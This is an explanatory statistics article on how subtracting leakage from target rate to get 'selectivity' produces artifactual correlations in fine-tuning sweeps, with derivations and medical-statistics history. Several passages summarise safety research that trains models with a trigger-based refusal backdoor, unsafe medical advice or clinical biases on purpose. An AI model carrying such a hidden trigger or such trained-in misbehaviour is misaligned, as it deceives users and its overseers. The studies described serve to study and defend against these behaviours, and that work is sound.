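# Artifactual correlations between target behaviour, leakage and selectivity in fine-tuning studies

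## What fine-tuning studies mean by target behaviour, leakage and selectivity

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works. A developer shows the model hundreds or thousands of example responses and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its own responses resemble the examples. The model usually learns what the examples contain, and often more. For example, training on reckless advice about extreme sports can make a model give reckless advice about cooking too. So after fine-tuning, researchers tend to measure how often the behaviour appears where they want it and how often it appears where they don't. Some then subtract the second rate from the first and call the difference selectivity.

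Computing selectivity by subtraction is convenient, but it makes the target rate part of the selectivity score. The two therefore tend to rise together across a set of fine-tuned models, and a correlation between them can look like a finding about training when it is largely a result of the arithmetic. Biostatisticians call this problem mathematical coupling.

### Knobs, runs and rates

A training knob (K) is a setting that the experimenter varies from one fine-tuned model to the next. It could be the learning rate (how far the weights move after each batch of examples), the number of epochs (passes through the data) or the amount of data. When the experimenter trains a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of all the model's weights, the knob could also be the adapter's size, or rank. A run is one fine-tuned model, produced from one base model, one dataset, one value for each knob and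 one random seed, which fixes matters of chance such as the order of the examples. A sweep is a set of runs with different knob values.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, ran a sweep of this kind. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on, for instance, unsafe medical advice, and varied the learning rate, epochs, dataset size, adapter rank, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). After each run, they sampled answers to medical questions and to questions on subjects absent from the training data, such as do-it-yourself jobs, and a separate language model judged which answers were unsafe. Each run therefore gives two rates of unsafe answers, which can be plotted as one point. They excluded any evaluation in which a quarter or more of the answers were incoherent or badly repetitive. That seems wise, since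 a model that produces such answers gives little unsafe advice on any subject, and its low rate outside medicine could be mistaken for a lack of leakage.

The target rate, T, is the share of responses showing the trained behaviour where the experimenter wants it. Leakage, L, is the share of responses showing a behaviour where the experimenter does not want it. Selectivity is the difference:

S = T − L

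A run with T = 0.80 and L = 0.30 has S = 0.50. The word "wants" applies loosely in safety research, where experimenters often train a model to behave badly on purpose so they can study the behaviour. Unsafe medical advice is the target in this sweep only because the training data contain it.

### One behaviour in two contexts, or two traits from one dataset

Two rather different experiments produce a T and an L, and it is easy to run them together.

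One design measures a single behaviour in two contexts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned "teacher" models to give a fixed refusal whenever the string "tq" appeared in a request. Hidden behaviour set off by a trigger like this is called a backdoor. They then trained smaller "student" models on the teachers' output and measured how much of the backdoor the students had picked up. The target rate is the share of refusals when "tq" is present. The leakage rate is the average share of refusals when one of six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" or "qv", takes its place. Selectivity is the target rate minus the leakage rate. One group of teachers refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% of requests with a wrong string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19% respectively, a selectivity of −0.03.

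Selectivity fell in those students because they hardly learned the backdoor at all, not because they became indiscriminate. It also fell in another model family, but there the students still refused on the trigger 79% of the time, while refusals on the wrong strings rose from 14% to 26%, so the backdoor survived and also spread. Sumit and colleagues warn that a fall can have either cause, and they print the underlying rates so that readers can tell which it was. Their data also show that selectivity is not the same as the target rate. When the trigger stood at the end of the request in training, the teachers built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, refused on it 99.5% of the time and on the wrong strings 99.0% of the time.

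The contexts need not involve a secret string. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to show demographic biases in clinical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They tested each model on case descriptions that contained the relevant feature and on counterfactual versions without it. They consider a high rate of biased answers on the trigger cases necessary, but because a model might give the biased answer for every patient, they also require a low rate on the counterfactual cases. They keep the two rates separate. Mukherjee and colleagues' sweep uses the same design, with the subject of the question as the context.

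The other design involves two traits, one desired and one not, that the model picks up from the same data. In a toy case from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), every training example answers a maths question in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these examples also shows both traits when it responds to requests unrelated to maths. Suppose the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. Then T is the rate of capitals, L is the rate of Spanish, and the experimenter can measure both on the same responses.

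Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that any intervention which stops a model from learning, such as a learning rate of zero, also stops it from learning the unwanted trait. Measuring whether the model still learns a desired trait shows when this has happened. The researchers also see a problem when the undesired trait is a broader form of the desired one, as when bad medical advice is the target and general malice is the leakage. A technique that restrains all generalisation then looks excellent, though few developers would want it. Their setups therefore use pairs of traits that both generalise, and they plot one against the other.

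The distinction affects what a difference score can mean. When the score compares one behaviour in two contexts, subtraction makes some sense because both rates count the same event with the same judge, and S is the extra refusal, or extra bias, that the right context brings. Subtracting the rate of Spanish from the rate of capitals is harder to interpret. The result depends on how easily the model picks up each habit and how strictly the judge scores it, and there is no obvious reason why a point of one should cancel a point of the other. Some papers still compute scores like this. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), which studies how to remove a class of images from a classifier's knowledge, defines selectivity as the loss of separability for the forgotten class minus the loss of accuracy on the retained ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses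 Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) instead defines it as a ratio of two drops, so readers need to check the formula in each paper.

### Inoculation prompting and its two measures

Tan and colleagues built their toy case to demonstrate inoculation prompting, which has become the standard example of an attempt at selective training. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds a short instruction to every example that requests the unwanted trait, here "You always speak in Spanish", and leaves the questions and answers unchanged. When the developer removes the instruction after training, the model answers in English, still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour generally. In GPT-4.1 the Spanish instruction also impaired the learning of capitals, so T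 fell along with L, but this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

The method fails in two known ways. Prompts that resemble the instruction can bring the unwanted trait back, and the desired trait, which the model has seen only alongside the instruction, can weaken without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address both problems with a stratified version. They set aside 5% of the data as clean examples, which show only the desired trait. They pair these with varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, and repeat the examples until they fill a quarter of the training positions. All other examples still get the inoculation prompt.

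They define leakage as the average expression of the undesired trait under "non-eliciting" prompts, meaning prompts that do not request it. This is more demanding than a single test under a neutral prompt. In a post that preceded the paper, Dymkiewicz and colleagues list six families of non-eliciting prompts: no system prompt, prompts with the same structure as the inoculation prompt, negations of it, prompts sharing its keywords, prompts on a neighbouring subject, and irrelevant prompts. Retention, which serves as T, is the expression of the desired trait on new questions under a standard helpful-assistant prompt.

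These measures are average scores and not always shares of responses. For the capitals trait, for example, the score is the fraction of letters in upper case. To average over several pairs of traits, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also rescale each measure so that 0 is the score of the model before fine-tuning and 1 is the score of a reference model. For the desired trait, the reference model is trained only on clean data, and for the undesired trait, only on mixed data. A retention of 0.6 and a leakage of 0.6 are therefore on different scales. The researchers report the two measures separately and do not need to subtract one from the other.

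Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, address a different weakness: anybody can type an English instruction. They replace the instruction with an invented word, a new token that they train on about a thousand matched pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. This word is the whole inoculation prompt during fine-tuning, and they delete it from the model's vocabulary before release. Their leakage measure averages the unwanted trait over the same six families of prompts. On the harmful-advice tasks, the trait is scored by a judge who rates how dangerous the answers are from 0 to 1. On these tasks, retention is the share of answers, with no system prompt or a neutral one, that contain at least a sentence of historical background, the desired trait in the data. The trigger rate is how often the unwanted trait returns when someone types the English instruction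 or a close variant.

Leakage and retention also have separate columns, because leakage alone can be misleading. With the OLMo model on medical advice, leakage was 0.345 under stratified inoculation and 0.189 under the neologism version, which would look like a clear improvement if retention hadn't also fallen from 54.7% to 14.8%. Africa and Holmes attribute the lost retention to the trained token and count it as a shortcoming of their method. They used the same training settings and three seeds for every method, so the results compare methods rather than different settings of one method.

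### Where selectivity as a difference comes from

The practice of subtracting a control score and calling the result selectivity goes back at least to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activations. If it succeeds, the activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have been powerful enough to learn the task by itself. To separate these possibilities, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it could do only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

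A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The real-task accuracies are almost identical, so the gap in selectivity must come from the control task. In another comparison, the model's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang thus first used the difference score to compare probes that matched, or nearly matched, on the target. A sweep of fine-tuning runs lacks the protection of this matching, because T may range from almost nothing to almost everything.

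The measure is still used. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives it in its original form, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it with a different accuracy statistic. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure because the control task ranked a new kind of probe as the least selective of those tested, while other experiments in the paper pointed the opposite way. The objection is to whether random labels really isolate what the probe can do alone, not to the subtraction. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning researchers took the measure from probing. Sumit and colleagues link their control strings to earlier work on false triggering in backdoors, and subtracting a control is a natural enough idea that the two fields could have arrived at it independently.

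### The inference from a sweep

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line across a set of runs. To correlate T with S, one multiplies each run's difference from the average T by its difference from the average S, averages these products over all the runs, and divides by the product of the two standard deviations. The result, r, lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when runs with an above-average target rate also tend to have above-average selectivity, and it is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line. When r is near 0, a straight line helps little in predicting one quantity from the other. The same pattern of points gives the same r, whatever produced it.

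In an invented example, training for three epochs instead of one raises a model's target rate (T) from 40% to 70% and its selectivity (S) from 0.30 to 0.45. Other runs in the sweep look similar, so T and S correlate strongly and both rise with the number of epochs. This pattern does not establish that longer training makes the behaviour more selective by teaching the model where the behaviour belongs.

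But leakage in this example also rose, from 10% to 25%, as might happen if the longer training simply strengthened learning in general. Because S is calculated partly from T, such training can raise both S and T without making the model any better at telling the right context from the wrong one.

Results from real models give some reason to take this rival reading seriously. When Mukherjee and colleagues plotted their runs on a suitable scale, changes to the learning rate, weight decay and length of training mostly moved a model along one line, so leakage rose and fell with the target rate. Adjusting these settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening the advice itself. The choice of which layers to train was an exception. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave less leakage at the same target rate once the model had learned the target behaviour well,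 but it made little difference for sycophancy.

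## How a score correlates with a difference that contains it

Selectivity, the gap between the target rate and leakage, can increase with the target rate even when leakage does too, as it mostly did in Mukherjee and colleagues' sweep. This happens when leakage rises by less than the target rate does. The correlation between the target rate and selectivity follows from how steeply leakage rises with the target rate and how much each rate varies across the runs.

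### The formula

The covariance is the average product of deviations that a correlation starts from, and the variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself. Because S = T − L, a run's deviation in selectivity is its deviation in target rate minus its deviation in leakage. Multiplying this by the deviation in target rate and averaging over the runs gives

cov(T, S) = var(T) − cov(T, L)

The var(T) term is there only because S contains T, and it is positive in any sweep where the target rate varies at all. To turn the covariance into a correlation, one divides by the standard deviations of T and S. Write σT and σL for the standard deviations of the target rate and leakage, and ρ for the correlation between them. Then cov(T, L) is ρσTσL, the variance of S is σT² + σL² − 2ρσTσL, and one σT cancels:

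r(T, S) = (σT − ρσL) / √(σT² + σL² − 2ρσTσL)

The denominator is positive, so the correlation has the same sign as σT − ρσL. This is positive whenever ρσL/σT, the slope of the straight line fitted to leakage against target rate, is below 1. The target rate therefore correlates positively with selectivity whenever leakage rises, on average, by less than one point for each point of target rate. This condition is easy to meet, because the training data contain examples of the behaviour in the target context, so almost any setting that strengthens or weakens learning should change the rate there more than the rate elsewhere.

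The formula holds even for perfectly measured rates, because its derivation does not involve chance error. Measurement noise can add to the correlation.

If T and L are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and have equal variance, the formula gives a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) show this with random numbers in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, written for researchers who study whether the effect of magnetic or electrical brain stimulation depends on baseline performance. They drew 50 pairs of independent random numbers to represent performance before and after stimulation. The two columns correlated at only −0.04, but the "before" column correlated at −0.67 with the change (p < 0.001). Selectivity subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the correlation +0.67.

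### An invented sweep

Suppose that across a sweep the target rate has a standard deviation of 0.25, leakage has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the two correlate at 0.8. The variance of S is then 0.0625 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.0325, and its standard deviation is 0.18. The top of the formula is 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.17. So

r(T, S) = 0.17 / 0.18 = 0.94

The slope of leakage on target rate is 0.32, so a target rate 10 points higher comes with, on average, 3.2 points more leakage and 6.8 points more selectivity.

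The same steps give the correlation between leakage and selectivity:

r(L, S) = (ρσT − σL) / √(σT² + σL² − 2ρσTσL) = 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.55

The correlation of 0.55 between leakage and selectivity should worry a reader more than the 0.94 between target rate and selectivity. Selectivity (S) subtracts leakage so that models that leak more score lower, yet the leakier runs in this sweep tend to score higher. This happens because each extra point of leakage comes with, on average, two extra points of target rate (0.8 × 0.25 / 0.10), so S still rises. Anyone who takes 0.94 as evidence that stronger learning causes selectivity ought, by the same reasoning, to take 0.55 as evidence that leakage causes selectivity, which is absurd. A researcher who used S to pick the best run would probably pick one that leaks more than average.

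It might seem that a correlation as high as 0.94 must at least depend on how target rate and leakage are related. It hardly does. Here are the results for the same two standard deviations with different values of ρ:

| Correlation of T and L (ρ) | Slope of L on T | r(T, S) | r(L, S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.16 | 0.95 | −0.66 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.93 | −0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
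| 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, runs that learn the target behaviour better leak less, as a developer would hope. In the last, leakage rises in step with the target rate. Yet r(T, S) is above 0.9 in every row. When the target rate varies more than leakage, r(T, S) cannot fall below √(1 − (σL/σT)²), whatever the value of ρ, and that minimum is 0.92 for these standard deviations. A researcher who knew only that the target rate's standard deviation was 2.5 times that of leakage could therefore have predicted a correlation between 0.92 and 1.

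The artifact can also produce a negative correlation. If the target rate hardly varies across the runs while leakage varies a lot, the slope of leakage on target rate can exceed 1. Exchanging the two standard deviations in the example, with ρ still at 0.8, gives r(T, S) = −0.55. This correlation would be equally poor evidence that strong learning harms selectivity.

### From bones to clinical trials

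Statisticians first met the problem in ratios. In 1897 Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, showed that two ratios with the same denominator can correlate even when the original measurements are unrelated, and he called this "spurious correlation". Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the derivation and an example with skeletons. Measure three kinds of bone, then put the measurements into groups of three at random, so that the bones in a group have no connection with one another. Within each group, divide the first two measurements by the third. The two ratios will probably correlate at close to 0.5, because a group that happens to include a small third bone gets two large ratios. The exact value depends on the coefficients of variation, meaning each standard deviation divided by its mean. With v₁ and v₂ for the two numerators and v₃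 for the shared denominator, the correlation is approximately

v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

which is 0.5 when all three are equal and close to zero when the denominator barely varies.

In medicine, this problem usually arises with a change score, the measurement after treatment minus the measurement before. Lega and colleagues trace the expected value of 0.71 to the psychologist Charles Spearman, and the warning about change scores to a 1962 paper by the statistician P. D. Oldham, who also proposed a correction. In 1981 the surgeon Joseph Archie gave clinical researchers a similar warning about what he called "mathematic coupling".

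This mistake led researchers to conclude that drugs for high blood pressure were more potent in severe cases, because in many trials the patients with the highest initial pressure had the largest falls. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (2013), the association disappeared under more suitable analyses. The artifact in these trials is a negative correlation because the initial value enters the change score with a minus sign. Selectivity includes the target rate with a plus sign, so the artifact there is usually positive.

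Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derived the full set of formulas for randomised trials. If we treat leakage as the score before treatment and the target rate as the score after, their change score is selectivity, and their formula for the correlation between change and baseline gives the 0.55 in the invented sweep. They call such correlations "purely a statistical artefact" that exists whether or not the treatment works.

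Their formula is correct, but their explanation contains two errors. They write that change and baseline correlate positively when ρ is larger than the later standard deviation divided by the earlier one, but the fraction should be inverted. Under their version, leakage and selectivity would correlate negatively in the invented sweep, since 0.8 is smaller than 0.25/0.10. They also write that change and baseline always correlate, but the correlation in the middle row of the table above is exactly zero.

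The same subtraction also appears in research that isn't about treatments. Physiologists disagree about whether the body limits its total energy use by saving energy elsewhere when people exercise more. Some of the evidence comes from studies that calculated activity expenditure as total minus resting expenditure, then correlated it with resting expenditure. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* (2023) tests this method on 100 simulated people whose total and basal expenditure were independent (r = 0.02). After the subtraction, activity and basal expenditure correlated negatively, much as they would if the body were saving energy.

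The same problem arises when comparing measuring instruments. *Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) warns that a plot of the difference between a new method and a standard one against the standard will always appear to show a relation, even where none exists. *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited* (Kronmal, 1993) observes that researchers have largely ignored warnings about ratios from Pearson and others. Biologists apparently still do, since *Dealing with 'the spectre of "spurious" correlations'* (2022) finds such comparisons in widespread use in their field. So it would not be surprising, or especially damning, if machine-learning researchers made the same mistake.

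### Ratios, percentages and indices

The coupling remains when a ratio replaces the difference. Since log(T/L) = log T − log L, the formula above applies with logarithms in place of rates. In logs, the target rate then correlates positively with the ratio whenever a 1% rise in the target rate comes with a rise of less than 1% in leakage.

That condition is easy to meet because many base models show some of the unwanted behaviour before any fine-tuning. Suppose leakage is 5% when the target rate is zero and rises by 3.2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the target rate. At a target rate of 20%, leakage is 11.4% and the ratio T/L is 1.8. At a target rate of 80%, leakage is 30.6% and the ratio is 2.6. The model looks more selective at the higher target rate even though both points lie on the same straight line. The ratio would stay constant only if leakage were proportional to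 the target rate.

Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is small. A weakly trained model with T = 0.10 and L = 0.01 has a ratio of 10, and one more leaked response per hundred would lower it to 5.

Some indices contain T in both numerator and denominator, such as (T − L)/(T + L). Dividing by the total adjusts for how strongly the model has learned if leakage is proportional to the target rate. But the index rises from 0.27 to 0.45 for the two models just described, so it has the same problem with leakage that was present from the start.

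Scores rescaled against a reference model, like those of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, cause a different problem if one is subtracted from the other. Dividing all target rates by one number and all leakage rates by another doesn't change the correlation between them. But it does change the relative size of their standard deviations, which affects how each score correlates with the difference.

Suppose that the reference model for the target behaviour in the invented sweep shows it 80% of the time. If the reference model for leakage leaks 40% of the time, the rescaled standard deviations of target behaviour and leakage are 0.31 and 0.25, and r(T, S) falls from 0.94 to 0.60. If it leaks only 20% of the time, they are 0.31 and 0.50, and r(T, S) becomes −0.28. The runs are the same in both cases and ρ is still 0.8, so changing the reference model for leakage is enough to reverse the apparent relationship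 between learning and selectivity. Two studies could therefore report correlations of opposite sign even if their fine-tuned models behaved identically.

Dividing two measures by the same quantity can also make them correlate when that quantity varies from run to run, which is the problem Pearson originally described. A researcher might divide both the target rate and leakage by each model's share of coherent answers, so as not to penalise models that sometimes produce gibberish. This raises both measures most in the runs with the fewest coherent answers. Prairie and Bird (1989), in *Some misconceptions about the spurious correlation problem in the ecological literature*, describe a similar case from the study of lakes. Ecologists had measured bacteria and organic matter per gram of dry sediment, found that the two correlated, and took this as a relation between bacteria and organic matter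 alone. But the amount of sediment was part of both variables and may have contributed to the correlation.

### Whether a true correlation can be an artifact

Prairie and Bird, however, think that only the interpretation of the ecologists' correlation was spurious, not the correlation itself. Their paper is mainly a defence of correlations between variables that share a term. In one of their examples, body weight includes the weight of the liver, so the two are coupled. A biologist who wants to know how the liver scales with the body should still correlate them, and it would be odd to insist on using the weight of a body without its liver. They quote the economists Kuh and Meyer, who held that the question of spuriousness does not arise when the hypothesis is itself about ratios.

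Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023) take the argument further in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, where they defend research that correlates stroke patients' initial scores with their later improvement. They point out that giving the difference its own letter removes the overlap from the notation without changing the correlation. One can also rewrite an ordinary correlation so that it looks coupled. In a sweep, for instance, T equals S + L, so the correlation of leakage with target rate is also the correlation of L with a sum that contains L. Chong and colleagues conclude that coupling between true values is a "notational construct" and no reason to distrust a result, but they accept that measurement error that enters both variables can inflate a correlation.

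This seems right as a point about the number. The formula is correct, and in the invented sweep the runs with higher target rates do have larger gaps between target rate and leakage. For a developer who cares only about the size of that gap, a higher S is a better result, however it came about.

Prairie and Bird accept a correlation between composite variables if the data suit correlation analysis, the variables represent the concepts of interest, and they do not share a large measurement error. Selectivity usually fails the second condition. A positive correlation between T and S supports the claim that the target rate rose more than leakage, which describes the gap between the two. But "training became more selective" normally means that a model leaks less than another model that has learned the target behaviour equally well. To support that claim, a researcher has to compare leakage at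 the same target rate, which r(T, S) does not do. Prairie and Bird call drawing the second conclusion from the first "spurious inference".

S can rise with longer training even when that training makes models less selective at every target rate. Suppose a researcher trains some models for one epoch and others for three, and varies the amount of data within each group. Leakage is always a tenth of the target rate after one epoch and three tenths after three. A typical one-epoch run has T = 0.40 and L = 0.04, so S = 0.36. A typical three-epoch run has T = 0.70 and L = 0.21, so S = 0.49. S is higher after three epochs because T rises by more than L does. But a three-epoch run with a target rate of 0.40 leaks 12% of the time, three times as much as a one-epoch run with the same target rate.

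Chong and colleagues' algebra shows that the difference score adds little. If b is the slope of leakage on target rate, then the slope of selectivity on target rate is 1 − b, and the residuals are the same size in both regressions. In the invented sweep, the target rate accounts for 64% of the variance in leakage and 89% of the variance in selectivity, but the typical error is 6 percentage points in both cases. The share of variance is higher for selectivity only because selectivity varies more than leakage, and most of that extra variation comes from the target rate itself.

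Testing r(T, S) against zero is therefore close to pointless. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, make the equivalent point about stroke patients. If scores before and after recovery are uncorrelated, the correlation between initial score and change can only lie between −1 and 0, so zero is a poor null value because it is at the edge of the possible range. They still think such data can contain a real signal. Following Oldham, they argue that if patients' scores vary more on one occasion than on the other, something must have caused the difference. A target rate that varies more than leakage is likewise a real result, because it means the training settings affect behaviour more in the target context than elsewhere. But this would be true of almost any fine-tuning that works, and where the target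 and the leakage are two different traits, such as capital letters and Spanish, there is no reason to expect them to vary equally.

Shuffled data give a better baseline for r(T, S) than zero does. *Dealing with 'the spectre of "spurious" correlations'* proposes a randomisation test for derived variables. A simple version for a sweep would keep each run's target rate, randomly reassign the leakage rates among the runs, and recalculate S after each shuffle. In the invented sweep, shuffling would remove the relation between target rate and leakage, but r(T, S) would still average about 0.93, close to the 0.94 found before shuffling.

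## Shared noise and the corrections used in biostatistics

An experimenter estimates a model's true target rate from the share of a limited number of answers that show the behaviour. If the model happens to show the behaviour more often in those answers than its true rate, its measured target rate and measured selectivity both come out too high, because both are calculated from the same answers. This shared measurement error is a second source of correlation between T and S, and it would exist even if every run in a sweep produced the same model.

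### A correlation among identical models

Suppose a researcher tests 30 copies of one model, each on 100 fresh prompts in the target context and 100 fresh prompts elsewhere. The true rates are T = 0.5 and L = 0.05 for every copy, but the measured rates will still differ. A rate measured on n independent answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate, so the standard deviations are 0.050 for the target rate and 0.022 for leakage. The two errors are independent, so ρ = 0 and the coupling formula reduces to

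r(T, S) = 0.050 / √(0.050² + 0.022²) = 0.92

That correlation is nearly as strong as the 0.94 in the invented sweep, where the runs really did differ. Using more prompts doesn't lower it. With 10,000 prompts per context, both standard deviations shrink tenfold, but the correlation stays at 0.92. The points would sit in a much smaller cloud, which would be visible in a plot but not from r alone.

The measured covariance of T and S equals the covariance of their true values plus the error variance of the target rate. Among the identical copies, the true values do not vary, so noise accounts for all of the measured covariance. When runs do differ, the real differences also contribute. In the invented sweep, the covariance is 0.0425. If each target rate came from 100 prompts, the error variance would be about 0.0025, so noise would account for only 6% of the covariance.

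The figure of 0.0025 is somewhat high, because the error variance is greatest at a true rate of 0.5 and many runs in a wide sweep have true rates far from that. Also, if all the runs answer the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises every run's rate together and adds nothing to the differences between runs.

### Regression to the mean and reliability

If a researcher tested 20 of these identical copies and kept the one with the highest selectivity, its measured selectivity would average 0.55, although the true value for every copy is 0.45. Most of the excess would come from the target rate, which would measure about 0.59. On new prompts, the chosen copy's selectivity would fall back to 0.45. This is regression to the mean, which happens because an extreme measurement is usually due partly to luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next measurement.

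Dividing runs into groups does not avoid the problem. Lega and colleagues took the same 50 random pairs that gave them a correlation of −0.67 and split them at the median "before" score. The low half appeared to improve and the high half to get worse, both with p = 0.008. Splitting the identical copies at the median target rate would make the upper half appear more selective by about 8 percentage points.

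How much this matters depends on reliability, R, the share of the variance across runs that is real difference and not measurement error. In the invented sweep the target rate has a variance of 0.0625, so with an error variance of 0.0025

R = 1 − 0.0025 / 0.0625 = 0.96

Biologists and doctors rarely have such good measurements. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) uses a reliability of about 0.69 for systolic blood pressure and cites a survey in which the median was 0.48 for behavioural traits and 0.30 for physiological ones. Researchers working with data like these developed most of the corrections below. They also had to get an estimate of the measurement error from elsewhere, because one reading per patient before treatment and one after do not show how large the error is. Fine-tuning researchers mostly avoid this problem,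 because the sampling error of a rate based on 100 answers can be estimated from those same answers.

Sampling is only one source of error. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* divides measurement error in patients into instrument error and short-term variation in the body, and warns that several blood-pressure readings at one visit may miss much of the second kind. Random seeds raise a similar problem. A difference between seeds is real if the question is how selective one particular fine-tuned model is, but it is noise if the question is what a learning rate does. Revealing that noise requires retraining with other seeds, because testing one model on more prompts will not show it.

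Fine-tuning studies usually measure behaviour with an automated judge. Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of the answers that show the behaviour and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. A true rate p is then measured, on average, as 0.05 + 0.85p. This shrinks the differences between runs by 15% and lowers R from 0.96 to about 0.95. If the same judge scores both contexts with the same error rates, differences in leakage shrink by the same proportion, so the slope of leakage on the target rate does not change. The slope may change if there are two traits, each with its own judge. For example, if the judge for capital letters had these error rates and the judge for Spanish made no errors, a true slope of 0.32 would appear as 0.38.

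Errors that affect a whole run are worse than sampling error, because using more prompts will not average them away. For example, a judge might be lenient towards long answers, and some runs might produce longer answers than others. If the leniency raises T and L equally, it cancels out of S. If it raises only T, it enters both variables in the correlation, just as sampling error does.

### Splitting the prompts

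Experimenters can remove the shared error by splitting the target prompts in half. They estimate the target rate from one half and calculate selectivity (S) from the other half and the leakage prompts. Chance error in the first half then has no effect on S. For the identical copies, the expected correlation falls from 0.92 to zero.

In the invented sweep, splitting the prompts lowers the correlation between T and S only from 0.94 to 0.84, and even this fall is misleading. Each half contains 50 prompts, so the error variance of each estimate doubles to 0.005, and noise that the two variables do not share weakens a correlation. With perfectly measured target rates, r(T, S) would be 0.94, the same as in the original calculation. The shared noise in that calculation increased both the covariance and the standard deviations, and in this sweep the two effects happen to cancel. The split therefore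 removes the shared error but introduces dilution, and the correlation that comes from T being part of S remains.

Medical researchers do the equivalent by taking a second baseline reading and correlating it with the change measured from the first. The simulations in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* confirm that the resulting correlation is too weak, because the second reading has its own errors. The errors of two readings taken close together may also be correlated, which leaves some of the original bias. Splitting a prompt set in half has this weakness when the same judge scores both halves, because the split corrects for chance in sampling the prompts but not for any leniency towards a particular run.

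The two halves are perhaps more useful for estimating reliability. In the invented sweep, the target rates from the two halves would have a correlation of r = 0.92 across runs. The usual formula for the reliability of the full set, 2r/(1 + r), again gives 0.96. This works even when the runs share their prompts and p(1 − p)/n overestimates the noise.

### Correcting the slope for reliability

Noise in the target rate flattens the line fitted to leakage against target rate, an effect called regression dilution. Some runs have high measured target rates by luck, and they leak less than runs whose true rates are that high. On average, the fitted slope b is R times the slope that perfectly measured target rates would give. Errors in leakage scatter the points vertically but do not bias the slope.

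The Swedish statistician Nils Blomqvist published a correction in 1977 that reverses the flattening. For selectivity it is

corrected slope of S on T = 1 − b/R

In the invented sweep b is 0.32, so the uncorrected slope is 0.68 and the corrected one is 1 − 0.32/0.96 = 0.67. The correction changes the result very little because there was hardly any noise. Lega and colleagues apply Blomqvist's formula to correlations as well as slopes, but it is exact only for slopes.

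In a narrow sweep, noise alone can make selectivity appear to rise with target rate. Suppose the true target rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and leakage averages 0.2 and rises by one point for each point of target rate. True selectivity is then the same in every run. With 100 prompts per context, the real variance of the target rate is 0.0009 and the error variance is 0.0025, so R, the real share of the observed variance, is 0.26. The fitted slope of leakage on target rate will be about 0.26 instead of 1. Selectivity will therefore appear to rise by 0.74 points for each point of target rate, with a correlation of 0.67. Blomqvist's formula gives the correct slope for selectivity, 1 − 0.26/0.26 = 0.

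The formula requires an accurate value of R and independent errors in T and L. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* found that underestimating the error leaves some of the bias in place, while overestimating it exaggerates the true relation. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the two contexts have separate prompts, but it is doubtful when the experimenter scores two traits on the same answers, as one can with capitals and Spanish, because an odd batch of answers may raise both rates.

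Dividing the slope by R also magnifies its sampling error. Fontanari and Santos simulated samples of 100 people with the reliability of blood pressure (0.69), and the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one, roughly as expected from 1/0.69² = 2.1. For some true slopes, the uncorrected estimate was more often closer to the truth, despite its bias. At a reliability of 0.96 the variance grows by less than a tenth, but in the narrow sweep it would grow about fourteenfold, and few sweeps contain enough runs to compensate for that.

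Fontanari and Santos therefore prefer to keep the slope and change the value they test it against. If the true difference between two measurements is unrelated to the first measurement, noise alone gives the change score an expected slope of R − 1. Selectivity subtracts in the opposite order, so for a sweep the value is 1 − R. In the narrow sweep this is 0.74, equal to the observed slope, so the researcher would correctly find no effect beyond noise. In the wide sweep it is 0.04, far below the observed slope of 0.68.

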